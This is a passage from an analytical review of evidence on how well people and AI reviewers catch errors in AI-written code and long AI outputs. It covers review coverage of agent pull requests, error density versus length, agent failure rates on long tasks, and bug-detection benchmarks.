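A review counted as hasty if approval came sooner than someone reading 200 lines an hour could have finished, so a 2,000-line change approved within ten hours was hasty. This roughly tests what happens when long changes get too little time, but the results were mixed, and haste made no significant difference in Qt 5.0 or ITK. The measure also misses many hurried reviews, because the time to approval includes any time the change spent waiting.

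The study's estimates sound more dramatic than they are because it rounds every positive prediction up to the next whole number. For example, it reports that a typical Qt 5.0 component with less than 60% review coverage should have at least one defect after release, but the prediction before rounding could have been 0.1. The study also counts defects by component, so it can't show whether bugs escaped more often from large changes than from small ones.

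### How much attention AI-written changes get

Agarwal and colleagues collected more than two and a half million pull requests from 2,860 public repositories that had both agent-written and human-written ones. The data run to February 2026, and the comparison mostly covers the period from May 2025 onward. Half of the agent pull requests (50.2%) received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of the human ones. Agent pull requests were also less likely to have more than 20 comments per 1,000 changed lines (27.8%, compared with 34.5% of human ones).

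Comments per line is a crude measure of attention because, like Cisco's errors found per line, it divides by the length of the change. One comment puts a 40-line change over that threshold, but a 2,000-line change needs more than 40 comments.

The gap here also seems to come entirely from pull requests with no comments. If all the percentages are shares of the same pull requests, 56% of those with at least one comment passed the threshold in both groups. So once reviewers commented on an agent's change, they were just as likely to discuss it heavily relative to its length.

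Human review of agents' pull requests also increased quickly. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the steady human rate of about 14%. The median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with Yu and colleagues' finding that individual reviewers approved more agent code and commented on it less over time. Both could be true if more changes get a reviewer but each reviewer becomes less careful.

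Teams also seem to decide which changes need a reader. Among projects that merged some work without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. That may be sensible, but it means a low comment count can reflect how safe a change looked as well as how carefully anyone read it.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, found a difference in the opposite direction. They compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 merged human ones from the same Python repositories. The median pull request had one comment in both groups, but the average was 2.24 for agents and 1.54 for people, apparently because a few agent pull requests had long discussions. The two groups did not differ significantly in the number of lines changed, so size is unlikely to explain the higher average for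 agents.

More discussion doesn't necessarily mean better review. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that more review activity was associated with a higher chance of merging for human pull requests but a lower chance for agent pull requests. Yet in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), getting at least one review was the factor most strongly correlated with merging for agent pull requests. A pull request may get its first review because somebody thought the change was worth reading, and a long discussion because the change had problems.

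The number of review rounds is ambiguous for the same reason. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues. Human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The reviewers may have looked harder, found more errors or had to repeat themselves.

### Owners and bots as reviewers

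People often review the work of agents they run themselves. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how often different people took part in reviewing merged pull requests, averaged across projects.

| People who took part | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person running the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
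| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the person running the agent counts as an independent reviewer, 65.5% of agent pull requests had an independent human review, compared with 48.0% of human-written ones. Otherwise, the figure for agents drops to 25.4%. The person running the agent didn't write the code, but they gave the agent its instructions, and they're unlikely to notice if those were wrong.

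*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset that much of this research uses. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review. But in repositories that also had human pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. The low level of review in the full dataset therefore seems to depend heavily on which projects use agents.

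Within those shared repositories, AI systems wrote 72% of the review comments on agent pull requests and 56% of those on human ones. About a quarter of the human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check. Apart from these instructions and messages to other automated tools, people wrote 0.43 comments per agent pull request and 0.74 per human one. They took part about equally often in both but wrote about 40% less on agent pull requests. These counts still include remarks such as "thanks" and "LGTM" (looks good to me). Duma and colleagues also did not control for the size of the changes.

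A bot's comment can still identify a real bug, and tests of AI reviewers on known bugs are a better guide to how often that happens. Researchers also can't fully separate people from bots in the logs. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) notes that people may post AI-written code or comments from their own accounts, and researchers then count that work as human.

Review comments can show whether reviewers looked beyond the changed lines, as they must to catch many delocalized defects. Farrag analyzed 92,042 comments on agent pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the automated method misses many references. Reviewers may also check other files without mentioning them. Even so, the code that comments mention is a more informative measure of attention than the number of comments.

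Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries how they decide whether an AI-written pull request deserves their time. Respondents wanted a limited scope, an explanation that fit the project, evidence of testing and someone who would answer questions and maintain the code later. The researchers call the work that falls to reviewers when the explanation, testing or ownership is missing "reviewability debt". A survey can't show how many bugs reviewers catch, but this extra work matters when review time is fixed. If a reviewer has an hour and spends half of it working out what a 2,000-line change is for, only half an hour remains for finding errors.

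### Size as a confound in comparing agents

Agents often add more lines per commit (a saved set of edits) than people do. *Agentic Much?* (2026) reports a median of 31 added lines for AI-assisted commits and 11 for human ones. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that 34% of AI commits and 24% of human commits added more than 100 lines. But a pull request can contain many commits, and whether agents' pull requests are larger than people's depends on the agent.

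Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 37,623 pull requests that people and five AI agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025. The table gives the median size of all their pull requests and the share of merged ones that Kraishan counted as reverted within 90 days.

| | Median changed lines | Revert rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 52 | 11.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 6.1% |
| Devin | 61 | 14.5% |
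| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 96 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 10.5% |

Claude Code's pull requests were about eight times the size of Codex's or Devin's, but they were reverted at close to the rate of human-written ones. This is weak evidence that size is harmless, because the revert analysis includes only 267 of Claude Code's pull requests, and their true odds of being reverted could be from 40% below the human odds to 36% above them. Large changes may also be harder to revert once other code depends on them.

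Codex had the lowest revert rate and Devin the highest, even though their pull requests were almost the same size. Either the agents differ in quality or people give them different work, and both make it hard to isolate the effect of size. The revert counts are also approximate. Kraishan looked at later commits to each pull request's most-changed file and searched for ones that looked like reverts, but some of those commits may have undone a different change.

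Kraishan also divides the number of later commits to that file by the number of lines changed in the original pull request. By this measure, Claude Code's work needed the least maintenance, with a median of 0.5 later commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people. But multiplying these figures by the median pull request sizes gives about 2.5 later commits for Claude Code and 2.8 for people. This is only a rough check, because medians don't multiply exactly, but most of the tenfold gap again seems to come from Claude Code's larger pull requests. The measure also counts later commits to only one file but divides by the lines changed in all files.

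Review times are just as hard to compare. Claude Code's pull requests waited a median of 12.6 hours for their first human review, compared with one to four hours for the other agents'. Kraishan thinks the size of Claude Code's pull requests is a plausible reason, and calls size "the confound to watch" in such comparisons. Reviewers may well put off a 500-line change, but a longer wait doesn't mean they spend longer reading it.

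In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran an automated code checker on 1,210 merged bug fixes by the same five agents. Cursor's fixes introduced an average of 8.3 new warnings each and Codex's 0.5, but the number of warnings per changed line did not differ significantly between agents. Most warnings were about code that would be hard to maintain. The study had no human comparison group, and it counted only warnings that remained after the merge, so it does not measure what share of problems reviewers caught.

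Pooling agents can reverse a result. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) analyzed 71,677 pull requests from six agents and found a gap of −21.8 percentage points linked to co-authorship. Without Codex, the gap was +23.7 points. Pooling could distort an analysis of size in the same way, because one agent might write most of the large changes and another most of the small ones.

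Large and small changes also come from different tasks. An agent may need thousands of lines to add a feature but only ten to fix a typo, and the feature can fail in more ways however carefully anyone reviews it. Reviewers also filter what gets merged. Farrag cites two studies in which larger agent-written changes were less likely to be merged, so records of merged code may contain only the better large changes.

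### Bugs that escaped review

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) comes closest to measuring how many bugs escape review of AI-written changes. The researchers followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 human ones from popular repositories and looked for bug fixes within 30 days that edited at least one of the same files. A language model then judged whether each fix corrected a problem that the earlier pull request had introduced. One of the researchers checked 60 of the fixes the model had accepted and found that it was right about 54.

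Over the same period, 3.68% of agent pull requests and 2.34% of human ones had a verified fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests (plausible range 1.10 to 2.39). Like other counts of later bugs, these rates are minimums, and they don't show whether agents made more errors or reviewers missed more of them.

Results in other studies were more favorable to agents. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues traced bug fixes back to the commits that seemed to have caused the bugs. Agent pull requests were less likely than human ones to contain such a commit in all four periods they compared, though the difference was significant only in the last. But they cite an evaluation in which only 39% of the commits identified by their tracing tool had actually caused a bug. That many errors could easily hide a real difference between agents and people.

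*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* took bug fixes made by people and checked who had last edited the same file. Each of the three agents it covers had made that last edit 0.33 to 0.56 times as often as its share of all commits would predict.

This apparently strong evidence that agents introduce fewer bugs may depend on who makes the fixes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that people opened only 27.4% of the verified fixes to agent pull requests, compared with 89.1% of the fixes to human ones. Agents mostly fixed their own work. Multiplying the fix rates above by these shares suggests that people fixed about 1.0% of agent pull requests and 2.1% of human ones, a ratio of roughly 0.5. Counting only fixes by people could therefore make agents look about twice as reliable as people, even when agents' work needs fixing more often. This calculation is rough, and the two studies cover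 different agents.

The data from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also show that the amount of review a pull request gets is a poor measure of whether reviewers caught its errors. Across all repositories, agent pull requests that later needed a fix had received slightly less review than the others. But within the same repository, and with the number of files held constant, a pull request with ten times as many review comments and other review items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. One with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds. Difficult changes probably get more discussion and still contain more errors afterward, so the reviewing itself presumably didn't cause the bugs.

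The researchers used the number of files only to adjust for size and did not report how the odds of a fix changed as the number of files grew. None of the other studies reports how often bugs in AI-written changes of different sizes got past review, either.

A study comparing escaped bugs in large and small pull requests would need to verify that each later fix repaired a bug from the original change. Large changes touch more files, so later fixes are more likely to overlap with them by chance. Among the agent pull requests that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed for the full 30 days, 1,032 had a later fix that touched one of the same files, but only 203 had a verified fix. Without that check, large changes would seem to have more escaped bugs even if they had no more than small ones.

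## Whether errors in AI output become denser with length

A 2,000-line change can have more undetected errors per line than a 200-line one even if reviewers check both equally well, because the AI may have made more errors per line in the longer change. In the earlier model, error density is proportional to length raised to the power g, where g is zero if density is constant, positive if it rises with length and negative if it falls.

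### The chance of at least one error

Many studies report how often an answer contains at least one error, which rises with length even if density is constant. If each of n claims has an independent chance e of being false, the chance of at least one false claim is

1 − (1 − e)^n.

In the table, 2% of the claims in a 10-claim document are false. That share either stays the same in longer documents or grows in proportion to length raised to the power 0.3.

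| | 10 claims | 50 claims | 250 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims, constant density | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| Chance of at least one, constant density | 18% | 64% | 99% |
| False claims, rising density | 0.2 | 1.6 | 13 |
| Chance of at least one, rising density | 18% | 81% | Over 99% |

At 250 claims, both documents almost certainly contain an error, although one has more than twice as many as the other.

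*HalluCXR* (2026), a test of AI models that interpret chest X-rays, has figures that look like rising density but may not be. The models hallucinated, meaning they stated something false as fact, in 35% of answers of 173 to 413 characters and in 97% of answers of 1,881 characters or more. If an answer in the middle of the shorter range has a 35% chance of a hallucination, constant density predicts 93% at 1,881 characters. Length alone therefore explains nearly all of the increase. (The very shortest answers were worse, at 59%, because of one model's output.)

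Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, checked what Anthropic's Claude told its user while writing a 21,000-line program. Two AI judges found that about 7% of Claude's factual statements and explanations were wrong, but that 22% to 23% of its responses contained at least one wrong statement. The true share of responses with an error is probably higher, since the judges scored only a little over half of the statements.

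### Longer answers from the same model

Comparing short and long answers can also mislead because whatever causes the errors may also make the answers longer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that answers with hallucinations tend to be longer. A model may write more when it lacks the information to answer correctly. Experimenters have to set the length of the answers themselves to test whether length affects the error rate.

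In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as viruses. Each request specified a length of 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words.

A language model then split each answer into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and compared every fact with a Wikipedia page. If the page didn't support a fact, the model rewrote the fact to make sense on its own, ran one Google search and judged the fact against the results. A fact counted as an error if neither source supported it.

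In the biographies, 94.5% of the facts were correct at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. In the other descriptions, the share of correct facts fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

The share of false facts rose from 5.5% to 9.5% in biographies and from 1.9% to 3.1% in descriptions. If this share grows as length to the power g, then g is ln(9.5/5.5)/ln 5, or 0.34, for biographies and 0.30 for descriptions. With an exponent of 0.3, an answer ten times as long has twice the density of errors and 20 times as many errors in total. In the random-search model, this increase in density would add 0.3 to the elasticity of undetected errors.

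Applying this exponent to a 50-page report would be risky. Most of the rise in error density in the biographies came early, with an exponent of 0.50 between 100 and 200 words but only 0.22 between 200 and 500. The density might level off soon after 500 words.

The automated checker is another source of doubt. On a sample of 786 facts, it agreed with the majority of three human checkers 89% of the time, so it was wrong about as often as GPT-4o was. Its mistakes could create a trend if they were more common in longer biographies. Those probably include more obscure facts, which one Google search is less likely to confirm even when they are true.

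### Running out of well-known facts

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the fall in accuracy, using the biographies.

One possible explanation was that early errors lead to later ones. A false fact made the next fact slightly more likely to be false (a correlation of about 0.1), but had no clear effect on the facts after that. The researchers also put mistakes, such as a wrong birth date, into the first sentence of a biography and had GPT-4o continue from there. The rest of the biography was 91.2% correct, compared with 90.8% when they left the first sentence unchanged.

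Another possible explanation was that the model becomes less accurate as the text it has already written gets longer. To test this, the researchers asked for a 200-word section on a person's career after a section on their early life. When the early-life section grew from 100 to about 400 words, the accuracy of the career section barely changed, from 92.5% to 92.3%.

The remaining explanation was that the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then has to add less reliable details. To test this, the researchers compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts. The text covering two parts was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate. For early life and career, for example, accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.3%.

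This supports the third explanation, though it doesn't directly measure GPT-4o's knowledge. It also suggests that errors would be denser in a report with ten pages on each of five topics than in one with two pages on each, but that adding new topics at two pages each wouldn't necessarily make errors denser.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found that longer answers based on retrieved documents tended to be less faithful to those documents, even though an AI system that looks things up shouldn't run out of facts in the same way. The correlation was strong on one set of questions (−0.56) but weak and not statistically significant on two others (about −0.25).

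Other newer measurements conflict on whether early errors affect later accuracy. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) asked models for several facts in one answer. Accuracy was lower for facts that came later in the request, and rose from 30% to 57% after four correct facts in a row. Some of that rise may occur simply because models get several facts right in a row when they know the subject well.

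*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) adjusted for this overlap between causes. Earlier errors and a longer answer so far were each associated with more errors later. Errors anywhere earlier in the answer mattered about twice as much as those among the last ten statements, whereas Zhao and colleagues found only a brief effect. The researchers didn't vary answer length directly, so their evidence on length is weaker than that from the GPT-4o experiment.

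The density of contradictions within a text seems to stay roughly constant as the text gets longer. In *Lost in Stories* (2026), the number of consistency errors in AI-written stories rose roughly linearly with length. The number of pairs of statements that could conflict grows much faster, so models apparently avoid most of the additional opportunities to contradict themselves. The correlation between length and error count was 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp but only 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose error counts depended more on other things.

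### Errors that lead to more errors

A wrong birth date has little effect on the rest of a biography, but later steps in a calculation or program often build on earlier ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with a very simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total.

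Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the fall wasn't just old mistakes carrying over.

To find the cause, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models lost less accuracy when the history was long but correct, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a history full of errors by making more.

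Versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning models could also add up far more numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, which implies about one error per 10,000 steps if errors are independent.

Reasoning may not entirely solve the problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a problem with a wrong attempt at solving it, and told them to check the attempt first. On one set of contest problems, accuracy fell from 51.9% to 18.8% for the small model GPT-OSS-20B, but only from 87.5% to 81.7% for GPT-5. On some other sets, the strongest models did no worse. Telling models that the attempt was wrong didn't restore their accuracy. This setup is closer to an agent retrying a failed fix than to one writing page 40 of a report.

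*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) also found that accuracy fell during long tasks, from 58% of steps correct in the first third to 44% in the last. The nine models were mostly small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current agents. The paper's projections for longer tasks are unreliable. It gives a 42% chance of completing eight steps at 61% reliability per step, but its own formula gives 2%.

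Some kinds of error can become denser as output gets longer, while others don't. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested the small model Qwen3-8B on a 400-step bookkeeping task. At each step, the model had to number a record, add two figures and say whether the record had appeared before. It never misnumbered a record in 8,000 steps, and its error rate for copying and adding stayed at about 0.4% per step. But its error rate for recognizing repeats rose from 0.2% in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

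Part of that rise came from harder questions, because records from 150 or 300 steps earlier could reappear only late in the task. When a record reappeared within 40 steps, the model missed it no more often in the second half than in the first. But it wrongly flagged 39 new records as repeats in the second half, compared with one in the first. In a long report or program, errors might likewise become denser mainly where the work depends on remembering something from much earlier.

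Serval also added 10 to the record number in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model carried on counting from the wrong number, but it recovered within two steps when a reminder of the correct number preceded each later step. One slip can make a hundred lines wrong, so whether errors become denser can depend on whether someone counts slips or wrong lines. A reviewer who finds the original slip can fix all of those lines at once.

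### Failure rates on long tasks

Researchers rarely have a record of every error an AI agent makes on a real task, but they can see whether it succeeds. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, ran agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long people would need for each.

Ord (2025) argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that these results fit well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks should succeed at 25% of two-hour tasks. This model applies the earlier formula for the chance of at least one error to fatal errors, assuming they occur at a constant density.

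Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, in which the total risk of failure grows as task length to the power κ. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if κ is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates were between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Because of this analysis, Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. With κ at 0.6, an agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at 35% of two-hour tasks, instead of the 25% expected under a constant rate, and the density of fatal errors would fall with length, in proportion to length to the power −0.4.

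But a curve like this can suggest a falling failure rate even if the rate doesn't fall on any task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a 50% chance of failure in each hour of work, and half are easy, with a 5% chance. In the first hour, 27.5% of agents fail. In the fourth, only 11% of those that haven't already failed do so, because most of them are working on easy tasks. Ord had warned about this in a 2025 footnote.

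Running the same task twice can help separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task, however much tasks differ in difficulty. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) applied this idea to METR's repeated runs and found no evidence for any model that the failure rate fell as a task went on. For the leading models, succeeding twice was typically about as likely as succeeding once at a task only 1.3 or 1.4 times as long, which suggests that failures become more frequent as a task goes on.

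That result depends on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm, such as independence between repeated runs. It also disappeared in the newer of two data releases for tasks where METR had timed people rather than estimated how long they would take. A task's difficulty for an AI may simply grow faster than the time a person needs. None of METR's tasks came in a short and a long version, so the data can't show whether agents get worse during a task or whether long tasks are harder from the start.

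An agent can also make many errors, repair them and still succeed. Failure rates therefore reflect only the fatal errors left at the end, not the total number the agent made.

### Errors per line of AI-written code

For code, the ideal evidence would be the number of confirmed bugs per line in small and large changes by the same agent on similar tasks. Most available studies use rougher measures. In the pull requests that Kraishan studied, Claude Code had the fewest later commits per changed line, but mainly because its changes were so large.

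Kraishan also searched about 1.35 million added lines for patterns that often indicate security problems, such as a password written into the code. At least one appeared in 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Claude Code's pull requests were several times as long, so we would expect this difference even if the patterns were no more common per line.

Kraishan's per-line comparison doesn't settle the question either. It ranks pull requests by the number of patterns per line, and more than 90% of them tie at zero. The reported difference between Claude Code and people is 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. The gap between the shares of pull requests with at least one pattern, 9.5% and 4.6%, would produce almost exactly that difference by itself.

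Leith's study is more informative about how errors arise, because it includes transcripts of Claude at work. Claude wrote all the code and tests for a program that recovers data formats from Apple software, while the user gave 678 instructions. Leith looked for places where a test failed, then passed after Claude edited something.

| What happened | Number of events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No error found | 90 | 85.7% |
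| Error in a test | 8 | 7.6% |
| Error in the program itself | 4 | 3.8% |
| Tests not updated after a correct change | 3 | 2.9% |

Claude had introduced an error in 15 of 105 events (14.3%), and it fixed all 15 before committing the code. But the method finds an error only if a test failed and later passed, so it can't detect errors that every test missed. The study also covers a single project and doesn't report errors by the size of the change.

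Three modules that did the main reverse engineering accounted for 79% of later changes to the code, and most blocks never changed. Some of these changes were improvements rather than repairs, but the pattern suggests that difficulty affects how much rework code needs. If agents write their largest changes for their hardest tasks, errors could be denser in large changes even if length itself has no effect.

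### When longer work has fewer errors per line

Agents can also reduce the number of errors in long work by testing and revising it. In the first example in this report, a 2,000-line change had either 40 errors or 16. Sixteen would remain if the agent made 40 errors and its own tests caught 60% of them.

Error density falls with length, though, only if long work gets more testing per line than short work. This is plausible, because an agent might fix a typo without running anything but write a full set of tests for a new feature. In Leith's project, the tests were slightly longer than the program. But more than half of the errors Claude fixed were in the tests. Testing therefore adds errors of its own, though these usually do less harm than errors in the program.

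*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that rereading without tests or other outside feedback doesn't consistently improve a model's reasoning and can make it worse. In one comparison it describes, GPT-3.5 was initially right 66% of the time and corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model was initially right 94% of the time and corrected only 16.7%. One proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer errors, but the errors they do make are harder to correct. Even so, the strongest model had far fewer wrong answers after correction, about 5% compared with 25% for GPT-3.5.

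Repeated revision can add errors. When Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its own answers, its accuracy gradually declined, whereas taking the most common answer from several fresh attempts steadily improved accuracy.

If an agent misunderstands a task and writes both the code and the tests, the tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding and pass. Long, well-tested work may therefore have fewer errors per line, but the ones that remain could be harder for a reviewer to find.

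Padding also lowers error density, but it doesn't remove any errors. Suppose a 5,000-word report contains ten false claims, and the AI adds 5,000 words of accurate background. The density falls from two false claims per 1,000 words to one, but the report still has ten. If a reviewer would have found 78% of them in the original, the random-search formula predicts that the reviewer will find only 53% in the padded version in the same amount of time. The number of undetected errors rises from about two to nearly five.

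## How well AI reviewers find errors in longer work

An AI reviewer can read a 2,000-line change in minutes and doesn't get tired, so a team could give longer work proportionally more review. This helps less if AI reviewers also miss a larger share of the errors in longer work, or if people have to spend a lot of time on their comments.

### Known bugs in real code changes

The best evidence on recent models comes from CRBugBench, the benchmark Yang and colleagues built from human-confirmed bugs. It has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two very large private code repositories at one company. In each task, an AI agent receives a copy of the project and a change to review, with its title and description. The agent isn't told that the change contains a bug. It can search the project and run code, then lists its findings in order of severity. Three language models vote on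 whether any of the top five findings identifies the known bug.

The best agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and caught 71.9% of the bugs in the open-source tasks. Its reviews cost $2.97 and took about ten minutes on average. Claude Opus 4.6, a model about five months older, caught 47.7%. Much of the gain seems to come from reporting more findings, about six per review for Opus 5 compared with about two for Opus 4.6. If only the first finding in each review counts, Opus 5 caught about 42% and Opus 4.6 about 36%, which narrows the gap from 24 percentage points to 6.

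Performance was up to 25.5% lower on the private code than on the open-source code. Reviewers could spot only 22.8% of the private bugs from the changed lines alone, compared with 46.1% of the open-source ones, and this difference explains about a fifth of the performance gap. The models may also have seen some of the open-source bug fixes during training, but they can't have seen the private code.

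Yang and colleagues say that people alone caught 50% of the open-source bugs, but that number comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They took half from bugs that reviewers had caught before the merge and half from bugs that surfaced later, so the 50% doesn't measure how well people review. If they had taken 80% from the first group, people would have scored 80%. Their estimate that people and the best agent would together catch 82.1% has the same problem, because it adds the agent's 64.2% of the second half to that 50%.

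Records of what the agents did show more about why they miss bugs. Across six leading models, agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs, commented on it in 80.2% and identified the bug in 56.2%. In only about a tenth of the misses had the agent never opened the file. In more than half, it had commented on the right file. These agents are more like the radiologists who looked at most of the abnormalities they missed than like people who overlook a T among Ls.

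Some agents trusted the author too much. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the code was supposed to do. Agents could have tested such claims, but they ran code in only 8% of their steps. This weakness could matter a lot if the author is also an AI agent that writes confident descriptions.

### What the odds ratio for size means

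Yang and colleagues also estimated that, with other factors held constant, the odds of catching a bug fall by about 41% for each standard deviation increase in the logarithm of the number of changed lines (odds ratio 0.591).

If an agent catches 71.9% of bugs in changes of one size, it should catch about 60% in changes one standard deviation larger and about 47% in changes two standard deviations larger. Its odds of catching a bug, meaning the chance of catching it divided by the chance of missing it, start at 0.719/0.281, or 2.56. Each standard deviation multiplies the odds by 0.591, so the first lowers them to 1.51, which is a 60% chance. This is only an illustration, because the odds ratio is an average over ten models and the best one may be less sensitive to size.

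Because the researchers took logarithms, an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the number of lines by some factor. If that factor is ten, going from 200 to 2,000 lines would reduce the detection rate from 72% to 60%. If it is four, the rate would fall to 52%. Either drop is much smaller than the one from 78% to 14% that the random-search formula predicts for a person with one hour. An agent has no fixed time limit, but it does decide when to stop. Half of the runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had ended by the 17th step, compared with the 35th step for Opus 5. The researchers think these longer runs may partly explain why Opus 5 did better.

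The odds ratio could understate the effect of size in practice. Agents did worse on changes that mixed several kinds of files, and much better on bugs visible in the changed lines. The estimate holds both factors constant, but large changes probably mix more kinds of files and contain more bugs that depend on distant code.

The limit of five findings could instead lower the measured rate for large changes. A large change probably contains several real bugs besides the known one, and an agent that reports five of those other bugs gets no credit. The limit probably doesn't explain most of the drop, since allowing ten findings raises Opus 5's overall rate only from 71.9% to about 77%.

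### Small synthetic bugs and large real ones

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested five mostly small or cheap models on 150 code changes. It measured accuracy with F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate (recall) and precision, the share of reported findings that are right. F1 is high only when both are high. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the five, scored 0.657 on changes of fewer than 10 lines and 0.043 on changes of more than 150 lines.

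But 100 of the changes were synthetic, each made by inserting a known type of bug into one of eight code templates, and none of these changes was longer than 40 lines. The other 50 were real bug fixes from popular projects, each at least 20 lines long. The split in the table follows from these length limits.

| Changed lines | Synthetic changes | Real changes | Haiku 4.5's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 92 | 0 | 0.657 |
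| 10 to 50 | 8 | 2 | 0.800 |
| 50 to 150 | 0 | 34 | 0.070 |
| Over 150 | 0 | 14 | 0.043 |

The score dropped sharply where the samples switched from synthetic to real. It was higher for longer changes in the mostly synthetic groups, but fell with length from 0.070 to 0.043 among the real changes, a small difference given that the last group had only 14 samples. The effect of length therefore can't be separated from the difference between inserted bugs and real ones in this study.

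The answer key for the real changes is also doubtful. A program made it by marking every line that a fix removed or changed as the location of a bug, even if the programmer was only tidying up. The models appear to have reviewed the fixes themselves, in which case a good reviewer might correctly find nothing wrong. Haiku 4.5 had an F1 of 0.066 on these changes, but 0.364 when Kumar and colleagues tried it on a different set of 50 real pull requests with a human-curated answer key.

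CRBugBench is better evidence because all of its bugs are real, whatever the size of the change. Its results suggest that larger changes make AI review worse, but by far less than a factor of fifteen.

### Planted errors in scientific papers

Several researchers have tested AI reviewers by planting errors in papers, much as the *BMJ* did with human peer reviewers.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The first set of errors was too easy for the models, so Litvak made them subtler, partly by deleting important information. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) used papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers.

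| Test | Papers | Best system | All systems or models combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak, psychology | 10 | 71% | 93% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, eight fields | 24 | 71.6% | 83.3% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 15 | 70.6% | Not reported |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 15 | 81.1% | Not reported |

These rates are far higher than the roughly 30% of major errors that the *BMJ*'s reviewers found, but the comparison is only approximate because the errors were different. AI systems also wrote or inserted the errors in all three tests, so these may be the kinds of mistakes that AI reviewers notice most easily.

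In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For example, one paper no longer included its statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask whether they had left out unfavorable results, but none of the systems did. Omissions may be especially hard to find in long work because a reviewer has to search the whole document to be sure that something is missing.

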